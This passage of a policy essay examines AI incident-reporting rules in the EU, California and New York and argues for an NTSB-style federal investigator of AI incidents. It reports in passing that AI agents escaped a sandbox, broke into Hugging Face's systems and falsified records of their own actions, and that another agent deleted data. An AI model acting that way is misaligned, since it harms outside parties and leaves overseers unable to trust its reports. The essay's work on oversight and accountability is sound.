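Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices, so it usually doesn't apply to an ordinary coding agent. It also requires providers to inform the authorities before changing a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of an incident's causes, a rule that would be useful in any investigation. Article 73 may apply to few systems for now, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, in most cases until as late as December 2027.

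The Act has a separate duty for developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet it. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. It calls for the chain of events, any related patterns such as near misses, and a root cause analysis that describes the model's harmful outputs and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. A company must provide updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

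This is the most demanding causal requirement of the four, but it focuses on the model and its safeguards. A company could describe both fully without mentioning that staff received an alert and let the run continue. Regulators could learn much more from the same report by asking for the decisions behind each failed safeguard.

It is unclear whether the Code covers internal models, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, so OpenAI's duty to report could depend on those agents.

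California's law does cover internal use. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of catastrophic risks from such use every three months. Of these laws, this requirement comes closest to making developers report latent conditions before they cause harm. The public can't read the assessments, though, because the bill, as reproduced by Sidley Austin, provides for confidential submission and exempts the reports from the state's public records law.

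California's AI law defines a reportable incident narrowly. "Catastrophic" means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack, partly because the law excludes the kind of evaluation the company was running.

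The second reason is open to dispute. One trigger is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The exclusion covers evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception of the developer, so the exclusion may not cover the agents that falsified records of their own actions. OpenAI could still argue that the falsification did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe, and under the law the developer makes that judgement first.

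When California requires a developer to report an incident, the report has to explain very little. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the developer gives the nature of the incident, its date and whether it involved the use of a frontier model. Brookings notes that the attorney general can seek penalties. New York's law creates an oversight office and shortens the deadline, but it doesn't require a causal analysis either.

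Shorter deadlines would not have helped much in July. OpenAI's first announcement came well within every deadline in the table, but its account of the agents' motive was doubtful. A duty to file a fuller explanation later would have helped more.

The deadlines also generally start when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so a 15-day deadline would have started only then. A company that never searches its transcripts can therefore still comply with the deadlines. The PocketOS deletion would probably have triggered none of these duties, since nobody was hurt and the loss was far too small.

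### The case for a federal investigator

In a September 2026 *Guardian* article, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes them at length. They argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to examine the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct, and that those who have examined them did so with OpenAI's consent.

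Arnold and Llerena model their proposed AI incident investigator on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the Uber crash in Arizona. The NTSB can compel evidence and testimony, question employees and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. The AI investigator could open an inquiry only after a clear trigger, and the inquiry would be limited to the incident. The law would protect confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a company doesn't face several technical inquiries at once.

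The NTSB does not write or enforce safety rules. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, partly because a regulator's decisions may have contributed to the crash being investigated. The NTSB publishes the facts, a probable cause and recommendations. Nobody has to follow the recommendations, but the department must respond to those addressed to it. A regulator that investigated AI incidents itself would have to ask whether its own rules had been too weak, a question that an AcciMap of the Hugging Face attack includes at its top level.

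The NTSB also separates its investigations from decisions about blame. Its rules describe investigations as fact-finding with no opposing sides. Manufacturers, operators and unions can take part because they know the equipment, but lawyers and insurers cannot. Federal law bars the use of the Board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, though litigants can use factual reports by its investigators. This gives companies a reason to cooperate and still lets injured people prove their case with other evidence.

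This does not protect everyone from punishment. After the Uber crash, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and later separately charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A blame-free inquiry can fully describe an organisation's latent conditions without affecting whom prosecutors charge.

At OpenAI, a body with these powers could have set its own dates and questions. It could have interviewed the staff who advised on 27 June that the run did not need to stop, and followed up on the researcher's remark about training. It could also have required OpenAI to make the deactivated research model available under secure conditions.

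Other proposals ask for less. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a coalition that wanted the administration to investigate this one case with help from independent auditors. Six House members from both parties proposed that auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce conduct regular security audits, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Audits can find latent conditions before any harm occurs, but an auditor with a fixed checklist may not look for unfamiliar ones.

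Congress can investigate too. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley told a subcommittee hearing on 30 September that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation to it. Senators can issue subpoenas, but a hearing is a poor place for an engineer to explain an honest mistake when the senator who opened the inquiry has already called the leaders' decisions reckless.

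### Secrecy, expertise, cost and liability

Companies would worry about secrecy first. A thorough investigator needs transcripts, training data and access to the model, all of which competitors and foreign governments would want. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A federal body holding material from every leading developer would be a much more attractive target, so investigators should probably do most of the work on the companies' own premises, as METR and Redwood did.

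Expertise is harder to supply because few people can design a resampling experiment or search a training run for the origin of a habit, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. Arnold and Llerena propose letting the agency work with outside experts such as METR. That would help at first, but those experts also depend on companies for access in their other work. The agency would need enough skilled staff of its own to recognise a weak analysis.

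The cost looks manageable. If three people spent eight weeks, or 40 working days, on each of METR's 44 incidents, the work would take 5,280 working days, or about 24 people for a year. The NTSB has about 400 staff and an annual budget of roughly $140 million, and METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Computing could add a lot, because eight weeks at the rate of the OpenAI inquiry would use nearly $2.7 million of model time per case. A public body should not rely on the company under investigation to provide that time free.

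Liability is the most difficult objection because both companies and the people harmed by their systems can raise it. Companies fear that an official inquiry will supply evidence for lawsuits. The day before the Senate hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an order against further unauthorised access rather than money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Hawley argued that a developer whose system causes damage should pay for it. Someone harmed by an agent could also reasonably object to any rule that keeps the best account of the causes out of court.

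The NTSB's compromise, which allows the facts to be used in court but not the agency's conclusions, seems better than choosing one side. Investigators can be frank about causes without deciding who is liable. Liability would still give companies a financial reason to fix problems, which recommendations alone do not.

The aviation model's rule for possible crimes would need rewriting. If the Attorney General decides that a crash may have been an intentional crime, the NTSB must give priority to the FBI. Breaking into another company's servers is normally a crime, and Hugging Face contacted the FBI, but no one at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack. Unless the law specified whose intent counts, any agent incident that involved hacking might go to criminal investigators first, and staff would have good reason to stay silent.

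If the agency investigated only incidents that caused a death or a billion dollars in damage, it would miss the attack on Hugging Face, all four Anthropic incidents and the PocketOS deletion. Unauthorised access to an outsider's systems would be a better trigger for a full inquiry. The agency could also sample near misses, where the latent conditions are present but nobody yet has damages to claim.
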